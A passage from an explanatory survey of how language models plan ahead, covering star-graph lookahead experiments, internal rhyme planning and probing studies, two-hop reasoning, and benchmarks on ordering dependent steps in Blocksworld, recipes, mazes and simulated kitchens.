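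The benefit for ordinary text is less clear. Thankaraj and colleagues trained models on short children's stories and used GPT-4 to compare the results. When they specified a future sentence as a goal, GPT-4 chose the new model's stories over those of a standard model given example prompts 77% of the time. Without a goal, it chose them only 40% of the time. The training made stories easier to steer, but the results give no sign that it made the model better at planning them unaided.

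### Training without a fixed order

Left-to-right prediction is only one way to apply the chain rule, as Noci, Bachmann and colleagues stress in *Thinking into the Future* (2026). The same joint probability can be split in any order. For the example path, predicting in the order 9, 61, 23, 88 makes each prediction a single lookup, which is why reversing the path worked so well.

A person can spot the best order for predicting tokens in a star graph, but the best order for a story or a long plan may be unknown or vary between examples. Factorisation-agnostic training therefore doesn't commit to a single order. XLNet (2019) learned to predict tokens in many orders. A 2024 method by Ouail Kitouni and colleagues hides randomly selected tokens and trains the model to fill them in from the rest. If 88 and 23 are hidden but 61 is visible, the model has to work backwards from 61. With other selections,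 it has to reconstruct longer or shorter stretches.

Hiding tokens during training can help even if the model still writes from left to right. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) hid or replaced random nodes in the correct path given to the model. This made small star graphs learnable, but success became rarer as the graphs grew. This method also trains the model on many more kinds of prediction, including some that writing from left to right never requires.

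### Whether the shortcut is really to blame

Frydenlund argues that the original task fails to teach lookahead because each correct node in the input makes the next one trivial to predict, so the model is never trained on shorter versions of the real problem. The proposed remedy is to provide those shorter versions.

In most of these experiments, Frydenlund kept ordinary next-token prediction with teacher forcing. The models were small eight-layer transformers trained on a constant supply of new graphs, so they couldn't succeed by memorising. Standard training failed even on graphs with nine nodes.

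Letting the goal be any node on the branch, instead of always the last one, was enough to make small graphs learnable. Finding 88 takes one lookup if the goal is 23 and two if the goal is 61. Mixing branches of different lengths also worked, as did training on certain trees and then testing on star graphs.

The models learned to choose the right branch when only the goal changed, even though the shortcut was still available for every later node. So the shortcut can't fully explain the failure. It removes some useful training signal, but other examples can supply that signal.

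Details of the set-up also matter a lot. Another group had tried varying the goal without success. When Frydenlund used the original fixed set of training graphs and the original prompt format, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. Link order also mattered, as standard training could succeed when each branch's links appeared in order from start to goal, even with other branches mixed in. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so when the links are shuffled, the network needs different ways of joining them.

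In another experiment, the models had to write the first and last node of every branch before giving the path. Listing these nodes requires following each branch but not choosing between them. Only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. The models often identified the first node on the list but couldn't find the node at the other end of its branch. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing a branch, not planning. But in this task, looking ahead consists of reconstructing a branch, so the experiment shows which part of lookahead is hard.

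None of Frydenlund's remedies worked reliably as branches became longer or more numerous, and the tests used at most five branches. The results disprove the claim that next-token training can't teach the task at all, but they don't show that it teaches lookahead efficiently.

### From star graphs to large models

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested no model larger than GPT-2 Large, and they say it's unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text generation. They expect it in problem-solving and creative writing that require looking ahead. A novelist has to know how a conflict will be resolved before writing the conflict, but a model in training can predict the resolution from the conflict and backstory already on the page. It might then learn to write arbitrary conflicts and force them to a conclusion. They didn't test this on stories, but they found that teacherless training needed fewer examples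 than standard training to learn three-digit addition, so a milder version of the problem may exist outside graph tasks.

The Llama results suggest that size and pretraining help, but only to a point. With standard training, the 3B model solved two kinds of graph on which the 1B model did no better than chance, but it was still at chance when a graph had twenty branches or when the branches were longer. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 could look ahead up to seven steps on star graphs without writing out its reasoning.

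Most plans also give a model more to learn from than a star graph does. In Blocksworld, after D has been moved off C, several moves are still legal, and the right one depends on the goal. Each remaining part of the plan is a shorter planning problem, which is the kind of practice Frydenlund found necessary. Binary trees have the same property, and models trained on next-token prediction did learn those. The star graph is therefore close to a worst case, and its results apply best to plans with one hard early choice followed by steps that are easy to predict.

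Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, offer a different explanation for short-sighted behaviour. They accept that training teaches models to plan, but argue that text written by people is slightly unfamiliar to a model, which makes its early plans unstable. On their account, the plans should become more stable as the context includes more of the model's own output.

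In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote lists of 60 guesses at people's heights, and regressions used the models' activations to predict numbers eight tokens ahead. The predictions became much more accurate as the lists grew. But the models always chose the most likely token, so the lists may have become repetitive, which would make later numbers predictable without any planning. The regressions also had thousands of activation values as inputs but only 69 lists to learn from at each position, so they could have found patterns by chance.

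Current reasoning models differ from all of these in a more basic way, because their reinforcement learning rewards complete answers they wrote themselves, with no correct path in the input to copy. Blondel and colleagues show that the ideal solution to a common form of this training is a whole-sequence model. But these models also write long chains of thought, so we can't infer from their success on planning problems how much lookahead they have learned to do internally.

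## How far ahead models plan without writing anything down

Some models do plan internally, for example by choosing a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Long chains of dependent steps are much harder for them, although tiny networks with the right training have completed twenty steps without writing anything down.

### Choosing the rhyme first

The best-known example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In a 2025 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the model found the rhyme before starting the second line or only at the end of it. They split the model's activations into features, components that each tend to represent one concept. Features for "rabbit" were already active at the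 line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

When the researchers suppressed those features, the model much more often ended the line with another word, such as "habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, it normally wrote about a peaceful night, but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

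The changes earlier in the line matter most, because if only the last word had changed, the features might just have stored a rhyme until the model used it.

These were a few examples from one closed model, so Maar and colleagues developed simpler tests and ran them on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each rhyme sound, they averaged a model's activations at the end of first lines with that sound. They then subtracted one rhyme's average from another's and multiplied the difference by 1.5 to get a "steering vector" from the first rhyme to the second. They added this vector at a single token and let the model write the second line. Most models produced the new rhyme about as reliably as they normally rhymed.

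To test whether the rest of the line led up to the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again. The prompt no longer showed that the line belonged to a couplet, but every model still produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. In similar tests on questions, steering at the question mark changed both the noun in the answer and whether the model wrote "a" or "an" before it.

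Maar and colleagues' claim that implicit planning is a universal mechanism looks too strong given what Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. One of their prompts was "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". To choose "is" as the next word, a model has to know that one dog remains. Models below 14 billion parameters could work out the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". In couplets, steering could change the rhyme in the larger models, but the resulting lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines had. These models mostly seemed to retrieve the rhyme near the end of the line.

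Both sets of results can be true if small models prepare for a rhyme only slightly, because Maar and colleagues' test counts any improvement over chance. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn to plan backwards from a word only after exhausting easier ways to lower their training loss. Teacher forcing may also weaken the incentive to plan, because it supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have written "a".

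### Preparing for later or leaving useful traces

Activations can help with later tokens even if the model isn't preparing for them. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why activations help with later tokens. In "pre-caching", the model computes something that doesn't help with the current prediction but will help with a later one. "Breadcrumbs" are features that the model computes for the current prediction and that happen to be useful later.

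Next-token training can teach pre-caching because later positions use attention to read the activations at earlier ones. If ℓ<sub>j</sub> is the loss at position *j*, and θ<sub>i</sub> stands for the network's weights as used at position *i*, the training signal is

∑<sub>i</sub> ∑<sub>j≥i</sub> ∇<sub>θ<sub>i</sub></sub> ℓ<sub>j</sub>

The terms with *j* > *i* train each position to help later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained some models "myopically" by leaving these out and keeping only the terms with *j* = *i*, which improve each position's own prediction. If these models do as well as normal ones, that supports the breadcrumbs explanation, in which the features a position computes for its own prediction are also enough for later ones.

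The first experiment used an artificial task in which pre-caching should help a lot. The model reads a series of random numbers and usually has to output the current one, but occasionally it has to output the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer network, but it can compute each sine as it reads the number and add them up later. Normally trained networks did this even when only 1% of positions required the sum. Their error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic networks and 1.26 for always answering zero.

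On ordinary text, GPT-2 did only slightly worse with myopic training, which keeps a model from learning to compute features for the sake of later tokens. Most of the useful information GPT-2 leaves for later tokens therefore seems to be breadcrumbs, features it computes to predict the next token that also happen to help later. Pre-caching, which means computing features specifically for later tokens, mattered more in Pythia 2.8B, a larger open model. Transformers can therefore learn to compute things early when this helps with the task, but small models seem to do little of it in everyday text.

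### What a probe can and can't show

Much of the evidence for internal planning comes from probes, but *Where's the Plan?* shows that they can be misleading. At the line break in a couplet, probes could read the coming rhyme from the largest models of three families (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B). The researchers then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma switched to the new rhyme in 63% of its completions at the most effective layer. Qwen and Llama almost never switched, because they were still getting the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

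This also makes some of Maar and colleagues' results harder to interpret. Steering at the last word of the first line may change the sound the model has to match, rather than any rhyme it has already chosen. Changes to words in the middle of the new line are better evidence of planning.

A probe can also learn to solve part of the task itself, so researchers need a baseline to compare it with. In *Where's the Plan?*, probes predicting the token eight places ahead in ordinary text did no better than a baseline that guessed from how common each token is. Probes predicted the rhyme word far more accurately, even though it was also about eight tokens away on average. Models therefore don't seem to plan every sentence eight tokens ahead, but they do store information about a distant word when the task depends on it.

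*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast in models trained on artificial tasks. The activations of models trained to produce strings from a grammar mainly contained information about the next few tokens, while those of models trained to find paths also contained a lot of information about later tokens.

### Seven steps in one pass

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis used the star graphs from Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments to measure longer chains, but asked models only for the first node on the way to the goal. Each model trained on graphs of a single depth, so it couldn't learn on easier graphs first.

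The researchers count each node after the first on a branch as a step. The branch 7 → 88 → 23 → 61 → 9 has four steps, and working back from 9 to 88 takes three lookups. They left out two-step graphs, where the answer is the node next to the goal.

To compare graphs with different numbers of branches, the researchers converted accuracy into a skill score, where *k* is the number of branches:

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

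A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 is perfect. A model passed a given depth if it clearly beat guessing for at least one of five values of *k* between 2 and 10.

| Model | Practice on each type of graph | Deepest level passed |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch on 100,000 graphs | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 3 steps |
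| Qwen 2.5 32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 4 steps |
| Qwen3 8B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 4 steps |
| Qwen3 32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 5 steps |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on 100 graphs | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

GPT-4o planned only two steps further than the tiny transformer, which couldn't get past three steps even with 32 layers instead of eight. Size helped more with the number of branches a model could handle. Qwen 2.5 7B, for instance, solved three-step graphs with ten branches, which the tiny transformer couldn't. GPT-4o solved graphs with ten branches of three nodes (31 nodes in all) but failed on graphs with two branches of six nodes (13 in all), so the total number of nodes wasn't the obstacle.

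The figure of seven for GPT-5.4 is generous, because a model only had to beat guessing. On graphs with ten branches, 26 correct answers out of 100 were enough. With examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4's average skill was 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six. At six steps with ten branches, it was right 42% of the time.

In other ways, the test may underestimate what these models could do. The researchers couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, and GPT-4o had only 100 graphs of each type to learn from. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, so newer models may plan further ahead.

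The results help explain why Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed completely. The shortest branches in their graphs had four nodes, one more than the tiny transformer could learn to handle.

### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

The training curves suggest that the hard part is finding a strategy. A model first learned to name any node next to the centre, which is no better than guessing. It then either jumped to nearly perfect accuracy or memorised the training graphs without improving on new ones. This is what you'd expect if partial progress earned no reward.

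Once a model had found the strategy, it could use it at depths that it couldn't have learned directly. Models trained on five steps beat guessing on graphs with up to eight, even though models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. When Qwen 2.5 7B failed on graphs deeper than those it had trained on, 95% of its wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch, like answering 23 instead of 88 in the example above. In those cases, the model had worked back from the goal but stopped too soon.

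Xu, Jettkant and Ruis also tried teaching the strategy explicitly. They trained the tiny transformer to write the route back from the goal, then removed the written nodes one at a time until it had to give the answer immediately. It solved six-step graphs with two branches perfectly, twice the depth it had reached on its own. With more branches, it still couldn't get past three steps. The network is therefore limited in what it can carry out, but those limits don't fully explain why it stopped at three steps when it learned on its own.

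Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, got much further with networks of only six layers. They used more varied graphs, with up to 41 nodes, and asked the networks for the next node on the way to a goal. When the training graphs were spread evenly across depths from one to twenty steps, the network was almost always right at every depth without writing out any steps.

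The mixture of depths probably helped a lot, because a deeper graph only requires repeating the same lookup, which a network can learn on easy graphs and then extend. When Saparov and colleagues trained the same kind of network on randomly generated graphs, few of which were deep, its accuracy was low even at five steps. Frydenlund's experiments, which placed goals partway along a branch, also suggest that mixing depths helps.

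The mixture may not explain the whole difference between the two studies. Saparov and colleagues trained on 883 million graphs, and their networks let information flow in both directions through the text. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained their tiny transformer on 100,000 graphs of each type and let information flow only forward.

The two networks also seem to have learned different methods. The tiny transformer's attention moved back from the goal along the branch. Saparov and colleagues' networks stored, for each node, a set of other nodes reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets. If 88 leads to 61 and 61 leads to 9, one merge can record that 88 leads to 9. The distance covered can double with each layer, as it does when a network tracks cups by combining neighbouring swaps.

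*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a simplified transformer with *k* layers can look ahead 1 + 2<sup>*k*−3</sup> steps, for any *k* of at least 3. For eight layers, the depth of the tiny transformer, this is 33 steps, provided the network's vectors are large enough for the graph. But the proof only guarantees that suitable weights exist. The paper's proof that training finds a search method is for two layers and for a model that writes out its search.

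Saparov and colleagues' networks also had limits. One trained on depths up to 12 could handle depths of 13 and 14 but nothing deeper. Fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew, and larger networks didn't learn the task more reliably. The researchers concluded that making models bigger won't by itself produce robust search. The small gain from the tiny transformer to GPT-4o fits that conclusion.

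Ordinary training text probably contains both easy and hard planning problems, but nobody has balanced them by depth. Large models might therefore learn to look further ahead in familiar kinds of problem than on star graphs. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis point out that if models have to write out complex plans, people can monitor them by reading their reasoning.

### Two-hop questions

Models also have to chain steps internally when they answer a two-hop question, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The intermediate answer is Texas, and the facts come from the model's memory instead of the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it answered this question. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento, which shows that it used the intermediate step and hadn't just memorised the final answer.

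In 2024, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts that appeared in separate documents. The models could combine two such facts when they reasoned in writing, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. They did better when one of the facts was real and already familiar. The failure on invented facts may therefore be due more to how fine-tuning stores new facts than to a limit on how many steps a model can chain.

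The order of the layers may cause some of the trouble. If a model identifies Texas only in a late layer, it may have already passed the layers that could have supplied its capital. Eden Biran and colleagues tested this in 2024 by copying activations from later layers back into earlier ones, which corrected many wrong answers.

Newer models are better at answering multi-hop questions without written reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported in January 2026 that recent models could answer some two-hop and three-hop questions about real facts this way, but did little better than chance on four-hop questions. Queen and Zou similarly found that the two-hop problem had weakened by September 2026 but hadn't disappeared.

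Hop counts and graph step counts aren't directly comparable. A star-graph prompt gives the model every link, while a two-hop question requires it to recall each fact. A model can also guess some two-hop answers from words that often appear together, but random node numbers prevent this in star graphs.

### Looking ahead while reasoning in writing

A model that reasons in writing might still work out much of its answer before writing it. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in Qwen3-32B and in a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that they trained to reason on 12 kinds of task. The researchers used probes to predict the next eight tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning as the models wrote.

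The probes generally couldn't predict tokens far ahead. For the 7B model, the correct token was among their top five predictions more than half the time only for the next two tokens, which is often just a word or two. They could predict further ahead on tasks with very regular reasoning, such as counting digits one by one.

In one task, models had to determine whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times. All the digits were in the prompt, so a model could in principle have worked out the answer before it started writing. But when the 7B model had counted all but the last digit, the probe was only 51% accurate, about the same as guessing. After the model counted the last digit, the probe's accuracy rose to 97%. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern.

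On questions about general knowledge or common sense, the probes could often predict the answer near the start, but these predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to respond immediately. Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret the early predictions as a rough impression of the answer, formed without a worked-out plan.

A model that is about to write out its steps doesn't need to do them all in advance, so these results alone don't measure the most it could do internally. But on the counting task, the models also scored close to chance when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so they apparently needed the written steps.

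Yan and colleagues ran a second experiment to test their theory that human-written text makes a model's early plans unstable. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to continue a list of 64 random numbers drawn from a bell curve, then repeated the test with 64 numbers that each model had written itself. If the theory is right, each model's first new number should be closer to the true average the second time.

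Llama's first number was clearly closer to the true average after its own list than after the original list for three of the seven averages tested, but further away for two. When the true average was 10, for example, the first number averaged 9.4 after Llama's own list and −1.9 after the original. For Qwen, none of the differences was statistically significant. Even the improvements are weak evidence about planning, because a model can choose a poor first number without having any plan for the rest of the list.

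## Putting dependent steps in the right order

A model that can't look far ahead will struggle to order a plan, because a step often has to be done early for the sake of a much later one. In 2024, leading models often couldn't tell which steps of a recipe had to come first, even when given the whole recipe. By 2026, frontier models could write very long plans when a formal description listed every effect, but they still missed unstated dependencies.

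### Dependencies as a graph

Because an action's preconditions must hold when a plan reaches it, one action can constrain another in two ways:

- **It supplies a fact.** Unstacking D from C makes C clear, so it has to come before picking up C.
- **It destroys a fact.** Stacking a block on C means that C is no longer clear, so this has to wait until after anyone has picked up C.

In a dependency graph, each action is a point and each arrow means that one action must come before another. When one action makes a fact true and another needs that fact, any action that makes it false must come before the first or after the second. An order is valid if it satisfies all these constraints. If no chain of arrows connects two actions, either can go first.

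### The Sussman anomaly

The Sussman anomaly, a Blocksworld problem named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, shows how these constraints can interact with only three blocks. Block C sits on A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C.

The obvious approach of achieving one half of the goal and then the other fails in either order. If the planner puts A on B first, it has to take C off A, and then it can't pick up B without removing A again. If it starts with the other half, it can put B on C immediately, but C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a tower of three. Either way, the planner has to undo the half it has finished, and the plan takes at least ten steps.

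The shortest plan takes six steps and switches between the two halves.

| Step | Action | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C must be clear, and step 4 will cover it |
| 2 | Put down C | The hand must be empty for step 3 |
| 3 | Pick up B | B must be clear, and step 6 will cover it |
| 4 | Stack B on C | This achieves B on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is clear because of step 1 |
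| 6 | Stack A on B | This achieves A on B |

The first two steps prepare to put A on B, the next two put B on C, and the last two return to putting A on B. Of the 720 possible orders of these six steps, only this one is valid.

A planner can also get the order right without analysing any of this. Putting every block on the table first, as Gemini 3.1 Pro often did on large Blocksworld problems, gives the same six steps. So the model's success on those problems doesn't show that it can work out unfamiliar dependencies.

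### Choosing before the reason appears

A classical planner can add a step anywhere in an unfinished plan. If it discovers at the end that C should have been moved out of the way, it can insert that move at the beginning. A language model writing a plan directly can only add steps to the end.

In the Sussman anomaly, the hard choice comes at step 3, when the model can pick up either A or B. It should pick up B, even though A looks like the natural choice because the model has just cleared it and the goal mentions A on B first. B has to go before A because step 6 will put A on top of it, and the model has to take that into account before it has written steps 4 to 6. Next-token training doesn't reliably teach this kind of lookahead, as the star graphs showed.

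People usually write instructions in the order they should be followed, so a model can learn that one step tends to follow another without learning why. Knowing the usual order is enough to reproduce a familiar recipe, but not to work out which steps could be swapped or what has to change when the starting situation is different.

### Routes a model has to infer

A good next step has to be possible now and leave a way to reach the goal. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies how transformers learn both requirements, and treats planning as finding a path through a graph. For Blocksworld, each node would be an arrangement of the blocks and each link a legal move.

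The models had to learn this graph from example paths during training and store it in their weights, whereas the star graphs in earlier experiments appeared in the prompt. After training, the models received a new pair of start and target nodes and wrote a path with no other reasoning.

The ideal method uses two tables. In the adjacency table, *A*(*i*, *k*) is 1 if a link leads from node *i* to node *k*. In the reachability table, *R*(*t*, *k*) is 1 if some route leads from *k* to the target *t*. At node *i*, the method picks any *k* for which both entries are 1. The researchers proved that a one-layer transformer can store both tables if its vectors have about as many dimensions as there are nodes.

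Training is another matter. In a simplified transformer, the score for moving to node *k* is

score(*k*) = *W*<sup>M</sup>(*i*, *k*) + *W*<sup>V</sup>(*t*, *k*)

The first set of weights learns the links that appear in the training paths. The second can learn that *k* leads to *t* only from training paths to *t* that pass through *k* after their starting node. Suppose some paths lead from 4 to 9 and others from 9 to 15, but no path to 15 passes through 4. The model won't learn that 4 leads to 15, although this follows from the training paths.

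This happens because next-token prediction trains a model to match the frequencies in its training data. In the simplified model, raising the score of node 4 for target 15 takes probability away from nodes that did appear on paths to 15 in training, which increases the loss. Tests on ordinary transformers with up to six layers were consistent with this explanation, and adding layers helped only slightly.

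In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on random graphs with 100 nodes. They compared ordinary next-token training with an improved form of two-token prediction, which gives the extra prediction layers the true next node during training. During testing, both models generated their paths one node at a time.

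| Nearest node already seen on a path to the target | Next-token training | Improved two-token training |
|---|---|---|
| The start itself | 93% | 95% |
| One link from the start | 87% | 90% |
| Two links away | 64% | 73% |
| Three or more links away | 31% | 44% |

The improved method raised accuracy on a Blocksworld graph from 78% to 86% with the largest training set. An older version of two-token prediction scored 76%, so predicting an extra token doesn't always help.

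Reinforcement learning offers another way around the problem, according to Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They proved that a basic form, which rewards only valid paths, amounts to training a model on its own successful attempts, which can include routes that weren't in the original data. In their experiments, reinforcement learning at first raised accuracy on new pairs, whereas further training on the original paths lowered it. But the model eventually settled on a single path for each pair, and its accuracy then began to fall.

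The claim in *ALPINE* that transformers cannot infer reachability was too strong. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had models memorise a single star graph with as many as 50,000 nodes. The training data included every link, but gave the first node on the path to the goal for only 75% of the branches. On the remaining branches, the models chose the right first node with up to 100% accuracy.

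The vectors for the first and last nodes of a branch ended up close together, so a model could choose whichever first node best matched the goal. The models seem to have done this instead of tracing the links one by one. When the researchers froze the vectors during training, the models failed.

It probably helped that the models learned each link in both directions, which proved critical on large graphs, and that the branches of a star never cross, so a model only has to identify the right branch. The method also requires the model to have memorised the graph, so it doesn't help with a new star graph in the prompt. A model might therefore infer missing connections in a domain it knows well but be unable to do the same for a problem it has just read.

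### Which recipe step must come first

*CaT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can tell which recipe steps must come before others, without asking it to write a plan. It has 2,840 questions about 57 recipes for which people had already marked the dependencies between steps. Each question asks whether one step must happen before or after another, such as "Must Step 8 happen before Step 10?" In half the questions, one step depends on the other, sometimes through intermediate steps, and in the rest a cook could do the two steps in either order, such as making dough and whipping cream.

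The table gives F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms. Guessing would score about 0.5. The last column shows how often a model gave matching answers to the "before" and "after" versions of a question when it also had to explain its answers.

| Model | Answer only | Answer, then explanation | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.70 | 67% |
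| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.58 | 0.69 | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.68 | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.73 | 80% |

Most models often labelled independent steps as dependent. When GPT-4o gave only an answer, it correctly identified 92% of the real dependencies but only 19% of the independent pairs. Lal and colleagues suspected that models were relying on the order in which the steps were written, so they swapped independent steps in the recipe and asked the same questions again. The right answer was still "no", but GPT-4o gave the same answer as before only 48% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-4o was relying on the written order instead of cause and effect.

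The benefit of explanations is puzzling because a model that answers first can't use an explanation it hasn't written yet. The improvement presumably came from the wording of the request. When GPT-4o had to reason before answering, it scored only 0.60.

Many of the explanations were also unreliable. People rated GPT-4o's explanations 3.8 out of 5 on average, but the average fell to 2.9 when explanations for wrong answers counted as zero. Among 50 of its wrong answers, the most common problem (40%) was missing a dependency that ran through an intermediate step. For example, GPT-4o wrote that cooling a cake didn't depend on mixing the flour, although baking connects the two. The small transformers in *ALPINE* had a similar weakness, but they had to recall their graph from training, whereas GPT-4o had the recipe in its prompt.

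A preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored 0.80 and gave matching answers 85% of the time. It still recognised dependence better than independence, but much of the earlier weakness had gone.

### Going back for a key

To get through a locked door, a planner may first have to move away from its goal to fetch the key. For *seqBench*, Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025) generated mazes in which some doors needed keys from elsewhere. The model was given a written description of the maze and three solved examples, and had to list every action. It could write out its reasoning first. The mazes had no loops, so only one route connected any two places and there was little need to search.

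In mazes with two keys, success fell roughly as exp(−*L*/*L*<sub>0</sub>), where *L* is the number of actions in the solution. A model succeeds about 37% of the time when the solution takes *L*<sub>0</sub> actions. *L*<sub>0</sub> was 86 for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash from April 2025, 40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 17 for Llama 4 Maverick and 10 for Llama 3.3 70B. Ramezanali and colleagues report the same kind of decline for GPT-5.

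Those figures reflect both the difficulty of ordering steps and the length of the plan. The researchers separated the two by keeping solutions between 40 and 60 actions long while varying the number of locked doors. Every model, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, did worse as the number of doors rose, so extra dependencies made the task harder even when the plan was no longer. Llama 4 Maverick's failed plans typically contained few wrong actions but left out necessary ones.

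Irrelevant facts lowered accuracy even more. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved more than 70% of these mazes when the description contained only useful facts, but about 20% when it had one irrelevant fact for every useful one. Shuffling the useful facts hardly mattered, because the order of facts about a maze, unlike the order of steps in a recipe, gives the model no hint to use as a shortcut.

### Cooking several things at once

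Ordering becomes harder when an action takes time to have its effect. A cook making a burger can cut the lettuce before or after putting the patty on the stove, but will finish sooner by starting the patty first and cutting the lettuce while it cooks. Planning around such delays is called asynchronous planning.

*Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated kitchen, using ten tasks without delays and ten with them, each in ten versions. To succeed, a model had to finish within 1.5 times the minimum number of steps. GPT-4o, from 2024, did best. These are its success rates.

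| What GPT-4o could write and see | No delays | Delays |
|---|---|---|
| The whole plan, written directly | 4% | 1% |
| The whole plan, with reasoning and the expected state at each step | 14% | 1% |
| One action at a time, with reasoning and the real state after each | 47% | 11% |

The gap between 47% and 11% overstates the effect of delays, because the tasks with delays were also longer, at 43 steps on average compared with about 30 for the others. But length doesn't explain the whole gap, since GPT-4o succeeded on 80% of attempts at a 24-step sandwich task without delays and only 20% at a 21-step task with them.

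In 53% of failures on tasks with delays, the main cause was breaking the rule that a station can hold only one item, rather than bad timing. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of stations in those tasks. It is a simple ordering mistake, such as failing to clear the cutting board before using it. Scheduling problems showed up more in the successful runs. Only one of the 11 with delays was as short as possible, compared with 55% of those without delays. In the others, GPT-4o often wasted steps, for instance by waiting while something cooked.

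### Dependencies nobody mentions

In all these tests, a model could in principle find the dependencies in the text or the rules. But the unstated effects that make state tracking hard also create hidden dependencies. For example, slicing raw chicken makes a cutting board unsafe for salad, but few recipes say that the board must be clean before you cut lettuce.

In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects that tracks such hidden changes. A program runs each plan step by step and records an immediate failure when an action is impossible, such as picking up an egg with a full hand. A latent failure doesn't stop the plan but spoils the result, such as serving contaminated food or leaving the stove on.

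Six models wrote complete plans for 100 cooking tasks. Lu and colleagues then prompted the models to predict each action's effects, check for hazards and revise the action if necessary. The table shows the percentage of plans with each kind of failure.

| Model | Any failure | Immediate | Latent | Any, with checks | Latent, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 46% | 17% |
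| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 66% | 32% | 76% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 85% | 29% | 48% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 96% | 48% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 99% | 46% | 99% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99% | 52% | 100% | 43% |

One of GPT-5.4's plans included handling raw bacon and then picking up bread with unwashed hands. With the checks, the model put the bread first and the bacon afterwards. In terms of the dependency graph, handling the bread requires clean hands, and the model had to supply the link that touching the bacon makes them dirty.

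The exact percentages depend on the designers' rules. For example, cracking a dirty egg without washing it counts as a mistake, though many cooks would overlook that step too. Immediate failures are less open to dispute and were more common in every model. The largest group of these came from steps that violated physical limits, such as being able to hold only one thing at a time.

Tracking the state and noticing hidden effects seem to be separate problems. When GPT-5.4 only had to write out the state as it went, its immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but its latent failures stayed at about 1.1. When it only had to check for hazards, latent failures halved and immediate ones barely changed. It could evidently identify contamination but often didn't unless prompted.

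Feedback from the simulator didn't solve this either. When GPT-5.4 could see the result of each action before choosing the next, immediate failures almost disappeared, but latent ones rose to about two per plan. The model could correct impossible actions because the simulator reported them, but the simulator didn't report food contamination.

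## Checking plans and recognising finished steps

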